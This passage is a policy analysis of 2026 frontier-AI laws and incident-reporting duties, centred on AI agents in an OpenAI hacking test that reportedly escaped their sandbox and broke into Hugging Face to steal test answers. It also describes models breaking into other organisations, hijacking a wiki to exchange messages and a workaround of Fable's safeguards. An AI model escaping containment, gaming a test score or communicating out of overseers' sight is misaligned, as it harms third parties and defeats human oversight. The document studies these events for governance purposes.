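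SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and a report with each new frontier model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

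A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model would have to give expert-level help with a weapon such as a germ or a nerve agent, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escape its developer's or user's control.

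New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law, and they removed the ban. The amended act takes effect at the beginning of 2027, as does a similar Illinois law, SB 315.

| Law | Models or companies with the heaviest duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
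|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | "Without undue delay" | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | 72 hours | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, 30 percent for repeat violations |
| SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
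| RAISE Act | As in SB 53 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The penalties in California and New York are small for companies that earn more than $500 million a year. The penalties in SB 1047 would have grown with the cost of the model.

### Preparing to react

These laws came early, but much of what they require is disclosure and incident reporting. A sceptic could therefore argue that they mainly prepare governments to react. California will have a plan to consult and an office to contact when something goes wrong, but its law does not forbid companies to build or release any model. Legislators in both states dropped the provisions that would have done so.

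The argument is much weaker against the European Act, which requires providers to reduce systemic risks as well as describe them and lets the Commission's AI Office enforce that requirement. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers meant to escalate in sequence. The office can first demand documents, then evaluate a model itself, and then require the provider to correct a problem. As a last resort, it can have a model taken off the market.

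Defenders of the state laws can reply that published plans change what companies do before a disaster happens. A company that has to assess a model before releasing it may find a danger it would otherwise have missed, and one that has to publish its safeguards may be embarrassed to have fewer than its rivals. SB 53 also prohibits large developers from breaking their own plans or misleading the public about catastrophic risk. California's attorney general can therefore enforce a published plan in court, which nobody could do with the voluntary promises of 2023.

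This is a real difference, but the company still writes the plan and can change it if it publishes the change and the reasons. The threat of a penalty may even encourage vague promises. KQED reports that, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. The disclosure laws did not prevent this, though they may make such changes easier to notice.

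Martino Lena points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that, in the EU, AI providers largely decide for themselves what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose these choices as choices. Campaigners and researchers recently urged the EU, in an open letter summarised by Uuk, to build up the capacity to check companies' claims. When the AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, the unit that would use them had 36 people, according to The Next Web.

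The events of 2026 are one test of whether plans prevent harm, and the result is discouraging. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team at OpenAI saw models reaching the open internet from their test environment in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the test. SB 53 had been in force since January. A single failure is little evidence of how often assessments succeed, because outsiders rarely hear about dangers that a company finds and fixes. But the clearest improvement came afterwards, in September, when OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting such events faster, after independent researchers had exposed another incident.

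The reply therefore seems right about what these laws could do, but so far there is little evidence that the American ones have done it.

### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. At least one of the models running the agents was unreleased. OpenAI announced its role on July 21 and also notified the EU's AI Office, though it may not have had a legal duty to tell any government.

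California requires reports of four kinds of "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through them. Three require actual harm, from bodily injury up to the 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage of a catastrophe. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and the financial damage was limited, so only the fourth could apply. It has three conditions:

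1. *The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring.* The agents bypassed their restrictions and used stolen answers, but they may simply have tried everything that worked, without hiding it.
2. *This happened outside a test designed to produce such deception.* This condition is probably met. OpenAI was testing hacking skills in a closed environment and did not plan for an attack on a real company.
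3. *The incident demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".* Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to satisfy, because a theft of test answers is a long way from mass injury.

The law probably did not require OpenAI to report the incident, because all three conditions have to be met and at least the last is very doubtful. KQED reaches the same conclusion by reading the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only tests meant to provoke the deception itself. New York and Illinois have essentially the same definition, so their shorter deadlines would make no difference. Even if a report had been required, it would have needed little more than the date and a brief summary.

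It is unclear whether the EU AI Act covers an unreleased model. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters thinks the intrusion probably falls outside the reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Article 55 applies to providers of models already on it. But Article 55 also mentions risks that stem from a model's development. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models involved, and if that model was already on sale in Europe, the exemption would be harder to claim.

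The second problem is whether the intrusion was a "serious incident". The Act's definition requires death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) doubt that the intrusion qualifies. They note that the Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but only in non-binding guidance. OpenAI has also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting such breaches.

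Legal scholars disagree about whether OpenAI had to report this intrusion. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that it did but might not have to report future ones. The case for a duty to report is stronger in Europe than in California, mainly because of the code of practice, but the exemption for testing leaves real doubt.

By October, the Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose model had got into three outside organisations, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Because the EU already had a law in place, it could react by demanding answers without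 first passing a statute.

### Similar events that would go unreported

Small changes to the facts can remove the duty to report or create one.

| Event | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in an internal test break into another company, and nobody is hurt | Probably no duty | Disputed |
| Agents use someone else's website as a message board and steal nothing | Almost certainly no duty | No clear duty |
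| Thieves copy a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and nobody is hurt | No duty | Duty under the code of practice, within five days |
| A released frontier model escapes control and seriously injures someone | Duty | Duty |

In the third case, someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, yet California does not require a report until a person has died or been injured. By then it may be too late for the state to prevent the harm.

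In the second case, which is real, OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki and exchanged messages there. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published in September 2026, says that OpenAI had not reported this to the AI Office, while The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites the Commission as saying that it had. Either way, it is unclear which provision would have required a report.

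OpenAI did not file a formal report on a third incident, in which its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May 2026. Independent security researchers made the incident public in September. They believed the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' account.

Arnold and Llerena object to the definitions because a company has to know whether an incident involved deception or increased a catastrophic risk before it must report anything, yet governments need the report to find that out. They would require short reports of unexpected behaviour, dangerous new abilities and security failures even when nobody has been hurt, and would let companies report the less urgent ones periodically to limit the burden.

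Küsters compares AI with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on certified aircraft. The most dangerous AI tests also take place before a product goes on sale, when the European and Californian reporting duties are weakest.

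## The Hugging Face intrusion and Washington's response in 2026

US policy on AI began to change about three months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to find security flaws in software. The change came from officials' worry about what attackers might do with such a tool, rather than from an accident or an exposed abuse.

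### Mythos and the June order

The Trump administration took office in 2025 intending to regulate AI as little as possible. It cancelled a 2023 order that required developers of frontier models to share safety test results with the government. Bullock writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that officials spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI, and dates a "remarkable shift" to the Mythos announcement. Kahn and Forlini report in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) that the director of the CIA and the head of the National Security Agency voiced grave concerns, and that financial regulators feared a new kind of attack on banks.

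In early June President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to protect their networks against AI-assisted attacks and to set up a classified process for testing new models' cybersecurity capabilities. The order also invited companies to give the government access to their models 30 days before release, but specified that it did not authorise compulsory licences.

Officials soon acted as if they had more power than that. Later the same week, after Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Fable, the public version of Mythos, the government placed export controls on both models. Anthropic had to switch the models off for everyone, including its own employees. The government lifted the controls two weeks later, once Anthropic had strengthened Fable's safeguards and agreed to help develop a common scale for rating how severe such workarounds are. Around the same time,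 OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request, then released it widely on July 9 after talks about its safeguards.

Review before release was thus formally voluntary, but a company that had watched Anthropic lose its two best models for a fortnight would hardly have felt free to refuse. The reasons for the shutdown are still in dispute. According to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Anthropic says the government described only one narrow workaround, and only verbally, while David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, says Anthropic refused to fix it. The government published no threshold or technical finding and offered no independent review, so although the shutdown was a form of outside oversight, nobody could check whether it was justified.

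A demonstrated capability triggered the measures in this case. They fitted it well, since they dealt with hacking and with a model's first release to the public, but they did much less about what a company might do with a model before releasing it.

In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act on June 4. It would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock thought its safety provisions were the best in any federal proposal so far, but that the override made the draft harmful as a whole. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that an event could count as a "critical safety incident" under the draft even if it caused no actual harm. The federal drafters had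 thus dropped California's usual requirement of harm weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion.

### What insiders knew before July 21

In July, OpenAI's models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which told the public about the attack before OpenAI did. The intrusion lasted from July 11 to 13, according to Reuters dates cited in Saunders's *The Model Hacked Its Own Exam*. On July 16 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose. OpenAI staff noticed clues over the weekend of July 18 and 19, and on July 21 the company announced that its models were responsible.

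People in the industry had seen similar behaviour before. Earlier that week, OpenAI had reported that the same unreleased model had escaped from other test environments without attacking anyone. Anthropic had reported that Mythos gained internet access during a safety test and emailed a researcher. Both cases appear in Kahn and Forlini (2026), *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls it an "open secret" among developers that they expected such an incident and did not know how to prevent it (Toner (2026), *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*).

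Several other intrusions had already taken place, but the public learned of them only afterwards. Ortutay (2026), in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, gives the dates for most of them:

- Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May. Google confirmed this on September 18, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it.
- An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics on June 18. The prime minister announced it on September 24 and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it.
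- Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs after the Hugging Face case and found that its models had broken into three organisations. It disclosed this on July 30 without naming them.
- Meta disclosed on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company during a test.

According to *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026), OpenAI's agents took over the German wiki in May, and the company's executives had known about it for weeks before Reuters reported it on September 4.

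### Why this intrusion drew attention

The main reason is probably that Hugging Face had no motive to keep quiet. In most of the other cases, the company whose model had misbehaved could decide when to disclose it, and several waited until a journalist or a government forced them to. Hugging Face told the police and the public within days. It was also a well-known victim, whereas the three organisations in Anthropic's case remained anonymous.

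The intrusion's timing also mattered. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, told Kahn and Forlini that the intrusion might not have led to regulation by itself, but that it came only months after Mythos had alarmed policymakers. His account fits the research suggesting that policy windows tend to open after experience accumulates.

The law professor Kate Klonick suggests a less flattering reason in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026). She describes three common reactions. Admirers marvelled at what the models could do, people worried about human extinction found the same abilities terrifying, and many security experts blamed OpenAI for poor engineering. Klonick points out that the first two groups both accepted OpenAI's account of a model too capable to contain. She thinks the company's apology also served as an advertisement, shortly before it planned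 to sell shares to the public. The historian Lee Vinsel uses the term "criti-hype" for criticism of a technology that repeats its makers' grandest claims.

OpenAI stood to gain from an impressive story, but that cannot explain all of the attention. Five days earlier, Hugging Face had called the attack unlike anything it had handled, and it did not yet know that OpenAI was involved.

### What followed, and what was already under way

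Congress had passed none of the frontier bills by early December, and the accord between the president and the companies was voluntary. The table also shows where each step came from, because several have origins that predate July 21.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal force in early December | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 23 | AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure |
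| July 23 | FRONTIER Act | Bill, since revised | Core of the draft of June 4 |
| July 28 | Letter from AI company employees | None | A week after the disclosure, but mainly about another risk |
| September 29 | Accord with six companies | Voluntary | Followed new incidents, but officials were considering self-regulation before July 21 |
| December 2 | SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Sponsors published an outline on November 19 |
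| December 3 | MONITOR Act | Bill | Its sponsor had called for monitors inside AI companies in September |
| December 3 | Deadlines for the accord | Voluntary | Added to the September accord |

The kill switch bill has the closest apparent link to the intrusion. Sponsored by Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, it would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them off. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to do so if a system could cause catastrophic harm, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). According to Klonick, the bill covers companies with $500 million in AI revenue and models that cost at least $100 million in computing to train. Companies would have to report safety incidents and could face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Two days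 is very little time to write such provisions, so the sponsors may have had much of the text ready.

The FRONTIER Act was already under way before the intrusion. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on the same day as the kill switch bill, but *Congress moves at tech pace* identifies it as the part of their June draft on overseeing frontier models. It would require risk plans, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The intrusion may have hurried the sponsors, but they had already settled on the main ideas.

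The bills then stalled. The Senate was in recess until September 14. On September 17, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. In Kingdon's terms, the problem and the proposals were in place, but the political conditions for passing them were not yet.

The September disclosures added to the pressure. On September 16 a coalition of campaign groups wrote to the Senate's leaders that the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts required a strong response (ARI, 2026). The coalition wanted binding federal standards and independent audits, and asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker national ones. Representative Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal the same day (Common Dreams, *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'*, 2026). Both groups cited incidents that had done limited harm to argue for rules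 against much greater harm, so those rules would be partly reactive and partly anticipatory.

### The accord of September 29

President Trump responded on September 29 with another executive order and a voluntary accord, which he signed with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies promised to regulate themselves, but the accord named no auditors and was not legally binding, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026).

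The timing suggests that the September incidents mattered more here than the July one. On September 25 OpenAI had reported that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with several federal websites, though it found no sign of a break-in. But Bloomberg had reported in mid-July, before anyone knew whose agent had attacked Hugging Face, that the White House was already considering self-regulation through a standards body run by the AI industry, modelled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed something similar in an essay, with membership voluntary at first and compulsory once the safety tests had proved reliable.

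In October the White House introduced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026). The accord had no dates until December 3, when the task force and the companies set deadlines for four of its goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). Each company is to hire an outside safety auditor by December 31, and standards for controlling models and reviews by company boards are due in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026).

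An outside auditor is better than a company checking only itself. But the company hires the auditor, and the accord gives nobody the power to make the company act on the findings. The accord could also weaken the case for a statute, as the federal health department's 1974 regulations did, though those were at least binding.

### The calls for a slowdown

On July 28, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. The letter came a week after OpenAI's disclosure and probably benefited from the attention. But the intrusion does not seem to have given the employees the idea, because they were mainly worried about the speed of progress, which has little to do with the security of one test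 environment.

Their employers took longer. Kahn and Forlini note that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face called for more regulation in July. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported it. Senator Adam Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that he was pleased the biggest companies were "clamoring for regulation".

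OpenAI's own pauses followed its incidents much more directly. It stopped training its most advanced models on September 26, the day after its report on the federal websites. Two days later it delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns. No law required either step, and OpenAI could reverse both at any time.

Anthropic's delay, by contrast, seems to have been anticipatory. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model reliably act as its developers intend). He said that no incident had prompted the delay, though outsiders can't easily verify a company's motives. Anthropic had learned in July that its own models had broken into three organisations, and that may have influenced its view of its security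 without being the immediate reason for the delay.

In the same essay, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Axios reported that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Sacks had earlier accused Anthropic of "fearmongering" and argued that the leading companies wanted complicated safety rules because start-ups could not comply.

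The companies' interests are a good reason to read their proposals carefully. But Sacks's version of the charge doesn't fit the federal bills well, because the bills place their heaviest duties on the largest developers. Even the June draft, which set a much lower threshold than the kill switch bill, exempted companies with revenue below $50 million.

The draft law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which leaked in October, points to a different danger. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and worried that Congress might pass it, consider the problem solved and lose interest in anything stronger. The industry would then benefit from a lasting light rule, and start-ups would have little to complain about.

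### The dispute over the right fix

Many safety researchers called the intrusion a warning shot, an incident that does limited harm but shows that a much worse one is possible. Peter Wallich, who used to work at Britain's AI Security Institute, told Kahn and Forlini that people had often dismissed such warnings as science fiction. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, stressed that nobody had intended or supervised the attack. The intrusion is good evidence that a model can attack an outside company in pursuit of a narrow goal, but weaker evidence about more ambitious aims, since by OpenAI's account the models' only goal was a good test score.

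Klonick accepts that something serious happened, but thinks the story of an unstoppable machine leads legislators to the wrong remedies, such as a kill switch. She argues that the real problems were that a company switched off its own safeguards, the test environment was badly built, and there was no outside oversight or clear liability. She would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent audits of how companies contain their models, security standards for tests, and liability for harm to third parties.

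The dates support her objection to the kill switch. The intrusion ended on July 13, and OpenAI's staff did not find the first clues until at least five days later. No official could have ordered a shutdown in time, because nobody who could have alerted the government knew whose models to shut down. A kill switch might still be useful in a different kind of case, such as a model that kept attacking for weeks.

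Klonick also writes that export controls already give the government something like a kill switch, as Anthropic discovered in June. This is true, although a statute with published criteria would be fairer to companies than the secretive process used that month. House committee chairman Brett Guthrie, a Republican, still backed a kill switch in October.

She also worries about lock-in. Her example is the cookie notices on websites, which many people consider useless but nobody has managed to replace. A poor AI rule could be just as hard to replace, particularly if legislators believed they had dealt with the danger.

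Her conclusion that the models escaped because "someone left the door open" is less convincing. OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards for the test, and its staff had seen warning signs in May and June. But the models also used a weakness nobody had known about, which a more careful company might have missed too. Both explanations are probably partly true, and her remedies would be useful under either.

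When Hugging Face was under attack, it asked an American model for help, but the model's safeguards blocked the work because analysing an attack looks much like preparing one. The company instead used an open Chinese model, which it could run on its own computers. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, concluded that defenders need open models without such restrictions. *Let's Not Tie Defenders' Hands*, from the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, similarly warns against hasty laws that might delay models needed for defence.

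Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so Delangue has a commercial interest in his conclusion. But the problem was real, and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University, who has no such stake, also thinks US policy should support open models that can compete with Chinese ones. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford expects governments to restrict open models instead, and argues that a state that disarms people must then defend them. The frontier bills focus on developers' obligations, so they would not settle this disagreement.

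### Models used inside companies

Toner argues that checks tied to a release date miss much of the danger. AI companies use their newest models internally, often to build the next ones, long before the public can try them. The June order and the informal reviews that followed applied before release, and one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released.

The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, illustrates her point even better. The government had discussed Sol's safeguards with OpenAI before the public release on July 9. The intrusion began two days later, while Sol was taking part in a test for which OpenAI had removed the safeguards that normally limit hacking. The safeguards on the public version, however good, therefore gave no protection from the version OpenAI was using itself.

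Toner would start by running the existing release tests regularly, perhaps every three months, on each company's best internal models. Later, the government could borrow practices from other industries. Bank regulators keep examiners in the offices of large banks, and laboratories follow stricter rules for more dangerous germs. She also wants to require companies to report incidents, since the public learned about this one only because both companies chose to disclose it.

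*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three federal bills that now address oversight of frontier models in detail. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in who tests models and when.

| Bill | Who would test models | When the main checks apply |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Before internal use and before release |
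| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Before release, which would require approval |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards; the July version relied on audits, incident reports and continuing assessments |

The SAFE AI Act responds to Toner most directly, and two of its provisions fit the facts of the intrusion. Its evaluators would resemble bank examiners and would test a model before the company used it internally. The act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, a description that fits Hugging Face almost exactly.

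The bill also goes well beyond them. Under the bill, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards could limit how fast a company's models improve, and could require human oversight strict enough to rule out fully automated AI research. Nothing in the Hugging Face intrusion suggested such limits, which are closer to the concerns in the employees' letter of July 28.

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. At least in its main requirement, the act has the weakness that Toner identified. Hashim and colleagues describe its licences as a formal version of what the Trump administration was already doing. The FRONTIER Act could reveal some internal problems through audits and incident reports, but it leaves more to the companies.

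None of the three would override stronger state laws. This is a large change from June, when Obernolte and Trahan wanted a three-year override, and perhaps the clearest sign that the year's events changed the content of federal proposals. But the incidents were not the only cause. Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections, and Obernolte had not formally joined Trahan's revised bill by early December.

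Even the SAFE AI Act may not fully address how the intrusion happened. The models broke out during a test, as did models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. A law that requires more tests of dangerous abilities will create more occasions for such accidents unless it also sets standards for the test environments. Klonick's proposals for security during tests are therefore needed alongside Toner's, whether government evaluators or the companies run the tests.

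Time may be the bill's greatest problem. Its sponsors had found only one Republican, Celeste Maloy, by early December. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, companies could keep using new models internally without the required tests until the summer of 2028.

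## Is it a mistake to wait for a disaster?

By early December 2026 Congress had passed no law on frontier models. A cautious legislator could defend the delay, because nobody yet knows which rules would work. A critic could answer that Congress is betting that the first serious accident will be small enough to learn from. Legislators have faced the same choice over banks, hurricanes and dogs, and researchers have studied some of the results.

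### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies have invested in it and customers depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer choices that are easy to reverse, since some of their choices will turn out to be wrong.

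Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) apply similar reasoning to AI in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*. They argue that the case for strong measures can weaken as the evidence improves. Closing borders does the most good early in an epidemic, when officials know little about the disease, and may do very little once it has spread. They think AI could follow the same pattern because its abilities are hard to predict and a fault in one widely used model can reach many products at once.

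The dilemma is more severe for some AI harms than for others. A company can change its chatbot overnight, so a law requiring it to remind users to take breaks can come late without being much harder to carry out. But nobody can recall a model's weights after thieves have copied them or the developer has published them.

### The case for waiting

Early rules rest on guesses, and a rule based on a wrong guess can last a long time. NIH's first rules on recombinant DNA were stricter than necessary, but a single agency could relax them within a few years. Congress finds it much harder to correct a statute. *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?* (Romano, 2024) gives several reasons why US financial laws persist. Opponents of a change can block it at many points, and legislators would rather move on than return to a problem they think they have solved. Companies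 that have paid to comply may also come to like a rule because it keeps out smaller rivals. Lloyd Blankfein, then the head of Goldman Sachs, described regulation as "a bit of a moat" around the bank's business. A mistaken AI law could similarly protect the largest developers from competition, giving them a reason to support it.

Real harm also shows drafters what to fix, as the 48-hour limit in the Take It Down Act illustrates, and helps bills win votes. The House passed that Act almost unanimously but never voted on the recombinant DNA bills of 1977.

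These are good reasons to wait until people understand a harm, but much weaker reasons to wait until it happens, because legislators often act after a disaster before anyone has established its cause.

### What waiting can cost

Waiting can work when the first disaster leaves intact most of what people want to protect. In the ferry example, the state lost one boat and could still make the other thirty-nine safer. An engineered pandemic, or a model that permanently escaped human control, might leave no one able to use the lesson.

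Other harms never produce a single event that everyone hears about, so legislators could wait for one indefinitely. Diesel fumes and the delusions of isolated chatbot users can do great damage in this way. Frequent harms can also come to seem normal. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows a term from epidemiology and calls a harm "endemic and unmitigated" when it has settled at a persistently high rate and become a routine feature of the system. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all disclosed break-ins by their models. If such reports keep coming and nobody gets hurt, people may start to see break-ins as an ordinary part of testing.

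Even a disaster that gets everyone's attention may push policy in an unwelcome direction. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, Americans responded by spending far more on science and education to catch up. An alarming AI incident, particularly one involving a Chinese model, could similarly persuade Congress to speed up AI development instead of regulating it.

Waiting therefore makes more sense the more visible, limited and reversible a harm would be. But the harms least suited to waiting, those that would be hidden, widespread and irreversible, are also the ones for which early rules must rely most on guesswork.

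### Hurricanes, earthquakes and September 11

A government can change its policy after a disaster without learning much from it. In the 2006 book *Lessons of Disaster*, Birkland looked for evidence of such learning in how the United States dealt with earthquakes and hurricanes. As one measure of public attention, he analysed *New York Times* stories from January 1990 to October 2002. Only 13 of the 376 stories on hurricanes appeared when no hurricane was in the news, while 210 of the 345 stories on earthquakes appeared when no earthquake was. Many of those 210 discussed the risk of a bigger earthquake.

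Similarly, Congress created a programme to reduce earthquake damage in 1977 but none for wind damage until 2004. In lecture slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare, Birkland attributes the difference to experts. He calls all natural disaster policy a "policy without publics", meaning no large group of citizens campaigns for it, so progress depends on specialists who keep working on the problem between disasters. California had long had such specialists for earthquakes, and they influenced its policy, but hurricanes had no comparable group.

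This is encouraging for AI, which has plenty of specialists who worry about it between incidents. But many of them work for the companies that legislators would regulate, which was not generally true of people who studied earthquakes.

Birkland also shows how a law can make prevention wait for a disaster. Under a 1988 act, the federal government gave states money to reduce future damage, but only after a disaster had struck, and the amount depended on how much the federal government spent on repairs. Up to mid-1996, this money came to less than 2 percent of spending on general disaster relief. After the Midwest floods of 1993, Congress made the grants more generous but still tied them to past disasters. In 2000, it created the first general fund for prevention before disasters. A later study estimated that each dollar spent on prevention saved four dollars.

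Successful prevention is also hard to defend. In 1997 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) started Project Impact, which helped communities prepare for disasters. When an earthquake did relatively little damage in Seattle in 2001, supporters credited the project. The Bush administration abolished the project that year, calling it ineffective. It was so new that its defenders had little firm evidence that it worked.

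Birkland's clearest example of a government learning the wrong lesson from a disaster is the US response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. In *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009), he argues that local emergency services in New York and at the Pentagon had responded reasonably well, and that the more plausible failures were in intelligence, military planning and immigration control. Congress nevertheless moved FEMA into a new Department of Homeland Security and left out the FBI and the CIA, which had more power to prevent an attack. Federal officials then concentrated on terrorism and neglected natural disasters, and in 2005 Hurricane Katrina overwhelmed the government's response.

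Birkland does not claim that the reorganisation caused all of this. FEMA's decline had begun before the attacks, and Katrina might have overwhelmed any agency. But his account suggests that a law passed after a cyberattack by an AI system could draw experts and money away from biological risks, just as the response to terrorism drew them away from floods.

### Laws written in haste

*Oversight in Hindsight* (Coglianese and Carrigan, 2012) followed a financial crisis, a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico and a mine explosion that killed 29 people. Coglianese and Carrigan argue that after a disaster, politicians tend to blame regulation first and act on incomplete facts, and that many also promote favourite projects that had lacked public support, according to a summary in The Regulatory Review, *Assessing Regulations in the Wake of Disaster* (2013).

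Their most useful point is that a disaster does not prove that the rules failed. A country that allows offshore drilling accepts some chance of an oil spill, which only a ban could remove. Investigators should therefore find out whether anything in the regulatory system broke down before legislators try to repair it. In a separate essay, Coglianese adds that it is unrealistic to cut agencies' budgets and still expect them to find every risk. After some disasters, the remedy may be to hire more inspectors rather than pass another law.

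The legal scholar Roberta Romano makes similar complaints about financial regulation in her 2014 article *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s and the Dodd-Frank Act after the global financial crisis. Romano argues that the main reforms in Sarbanes-Oxley were old proposals that Congress adopted with little research to show that they would work. Dodd-Frank required agencies to write 400 sets of rules and carry out 87 studies, and within a year the agencies had missed 104 deadlines.

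Romano's third example fits the argument about haste less well. Central banks and regulators have been negotiating the Basel accord, an international agreement on how much capital banks must hold, since the late 1980s. They had time and expertise, yet in Romano's view they did little better than Congress. She attributes this to finance changing faster than anyone's knowledge of it. If so, rules written calmly before a crisis would often be wrong too, and the same may be true of rules for AI.

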